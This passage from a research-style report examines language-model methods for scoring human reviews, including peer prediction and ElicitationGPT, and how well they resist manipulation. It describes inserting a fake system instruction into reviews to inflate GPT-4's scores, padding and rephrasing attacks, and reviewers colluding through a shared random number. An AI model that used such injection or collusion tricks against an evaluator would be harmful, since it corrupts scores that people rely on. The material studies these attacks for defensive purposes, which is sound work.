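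The theorem requires the peer to be careful and honest. The two reviewers' findings must be independent given the item, and different findings must lead to different predictions of the peer's review. The language model's error must stay below $\varepsilon$ for every possible finding. The paper calls this last assumption strong, and a firm would find it hard to check.

### Experiments with peer reviews

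The researchers tested both mechanisms on 300 papers submitted in 2020 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. GPT-4 rewrote the reviews in a standard style so that reviewers couldn't score well just by writing in a similar style. Llama 2 then estimated the probabilities. In 500 trials, the researchers replaced a human review with one written by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and measured how far the score fell.

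| Mechanism | Replacement | Average fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Without the abstract | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| With the abstract | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| With the abstract | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

All four drops were statistically significant, but individual payments would be very noisy. The differences were roughly normally distributed, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. The firm would need about 135 reviews without the abstract, or 20 with it, for a human's average score to exceed GPT-4's with 95% probability.

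These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they treat AI-written reviews as a stand-in for low effort. Later in 2024, *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, by Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, used the gain to compare language models on ICLR papers from 2023. Several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer, even when the scoring model had seen the abstract. Humans scored highest only when the scoring model had also seen the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors stated. The researchers suggest that models list everything the authors mention, while people leave out what seems obvious. Paying for shared information can therefore reward reviewers more for thoroughly repeating a paper's own points than for judging it.

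### Text written to please the scoring model

The same paper compared the gain with a simpler approach, having GPT-4o judge each review directly. GPT-4o's scores agreed somewhat better with an instructor's grades, but they rose when the researchers padded the review with meaningless sentences or had a language model rephrase it. They rose much more, by 0.72 standard deviations, when the researchers replaced the human review with one by a model that had read only the abstract. The gain-based scores did not rise significantly after padding or rephrasing, and they fell for the reviews based only on the abstract.

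*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) replaced the probabilities with a yes-or-no question. The score is a language model's answer to whether two texts describe the same item, minus its answer for a text about an unrelated item. Under adversarial attack, the method distinguished good responses from bad ones with scores of 0.70 to 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5, while other approaches could fall towards 0.5.

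*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) refined this method by dividing the peer's text into separate statements. Suppose a rationale supports three of the four statements in a peer's rationale about the same slogan, and one of the four in a rationale about another slogan. Its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Vague praise that supports half the statements in each rationale gets a score of zero. Across seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers, this version resisted manipulation best overall. Direct judging by language models agreed most closely with human ratings but remained easy to manipulate.

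This resistance has a theoretical explanation. Rewriting a text without learning anything new can't increase the information it shares with an independent peer's text. If the scoring model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible rewriting, manipulation raises the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. The researchers warn that the error may be large for unusual texts. Their tests used fixed edits, such as padding, rephrasing and exaggeration, so they don't show how well the method would resist manipulation by someone who adjusts their writing each week according to what paid best.

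*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, not to pay people. It reports that the method resists deception by the models.

### Scoring text against a trusted answer

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, compare university students' reviews of one another's homework with a trusted review of the same work by the instructor. Their method, ElicitationGPT, uses a language model to turn the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the proof is right. The method counts how often the instructor makes each judgment, and then records whether a student agrees, disagrees or doesn't comment.

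A scoring rule pays more for correct judgments that are surprising. Suppose the instructor finds the proof wrong in 20% of submissions.

| Student's comment | Proof is wrong | Proof is right | Expected score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "Right" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| No comment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who hasn't read the homework can't gain by guessing. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the 0 and the 0.375, which would raise the expected score for always writing "right" to 0.575. The table corrects this.)

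Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is the best strategy if the language model reads every text perfectly and students either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond its usual frequency. They also prove that, even if the model makes mistakes, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to do better than by answering "I don't know", whatever they write. Hidden instructions to the model don't help such a student, because the same text produces the same comments whether the proof is right or wrong. This second result doesn't cover students who have read the homework and use what they know to exploit the model's mistakes.

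Asking GPT-4 directly for a score offered no such protection. The researchers added a fake system instruction to each review to score a little more generously. The average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning about manipulation. In three classes of 12 to 24 students each, the most consistent version of ElicitationGPT had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 with students' overall grades, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for direct scoring. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance.

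The main cost is the trusted review. A firm could buy trusted reviews for only a random sample of items, as in the monitored-quality contracts discussed earlier, but it would then base reviewers' pay on fewer observations.

### Extra accounts, copies and collusion

Neither kind of text scoring limits what one person can earn from several accounts. If a firm pays for every review, someone who submits the same rationale from two accounts earns twice as much, a manipulation gain of 2, compared with at most 4/3 for two contributors under the Shapley value. Splitting the rationale between accounts is less useful because each account earns only for its own part. With ElicitationGPT, an account that says nothing still gets a score of 0.5, so the firm should pay only for scores above 0.5. It can also fix the number of reviews it buys for each item and assign them at random.

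ElicitationGPT pays a reviewer who copies a review as much as the reviewer who wrote it, and the original reviewer loses nothing. But under the Shapley value, copying lowers the original reviewer's pay, which gives them a reason to complain. Peer prediction can even reward both reviewers if the firm compares the copy with the original, because each text predicts the other almost perfectly. The theoretical limit on manipulation doesn't apply in this case, because the copier has seen the peer's text.

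Two reviewers can also plan this in advance. Suppose both put the same random 12-digit number in their rationales. If the language model gives each digit a probability of one in ten, each writer's score would rise by about 12 × ln 10, or 27.6. By comparison, replacing a human review with GPT-3.5's lowered the score by 10 points on average. Rewriting the texts in a standard style might remove the number, but the pair could agree on a specific false criticism instead. The yes-or-no method limits the gain because no score can exceed 1. Random pairing also helps, unless a large share of the pool follows the same plan. Under ElicitationGPT, agreeing on a false criticism earns nothing extra because the trusted review won't contain it. Colluders can still save effort by having one person do the work for everyone.

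Reviewers who consult the same chatbot can produce the same effect without planning to. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that their method might give GPT-4o the highest score if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o. A firm could include a chatbot's review in the synopsis, but people who reach the chatbot's conclusions unaided would then earn less too, just as they would if the firm added a chatbot's rationale to the pool under Shapley pay.
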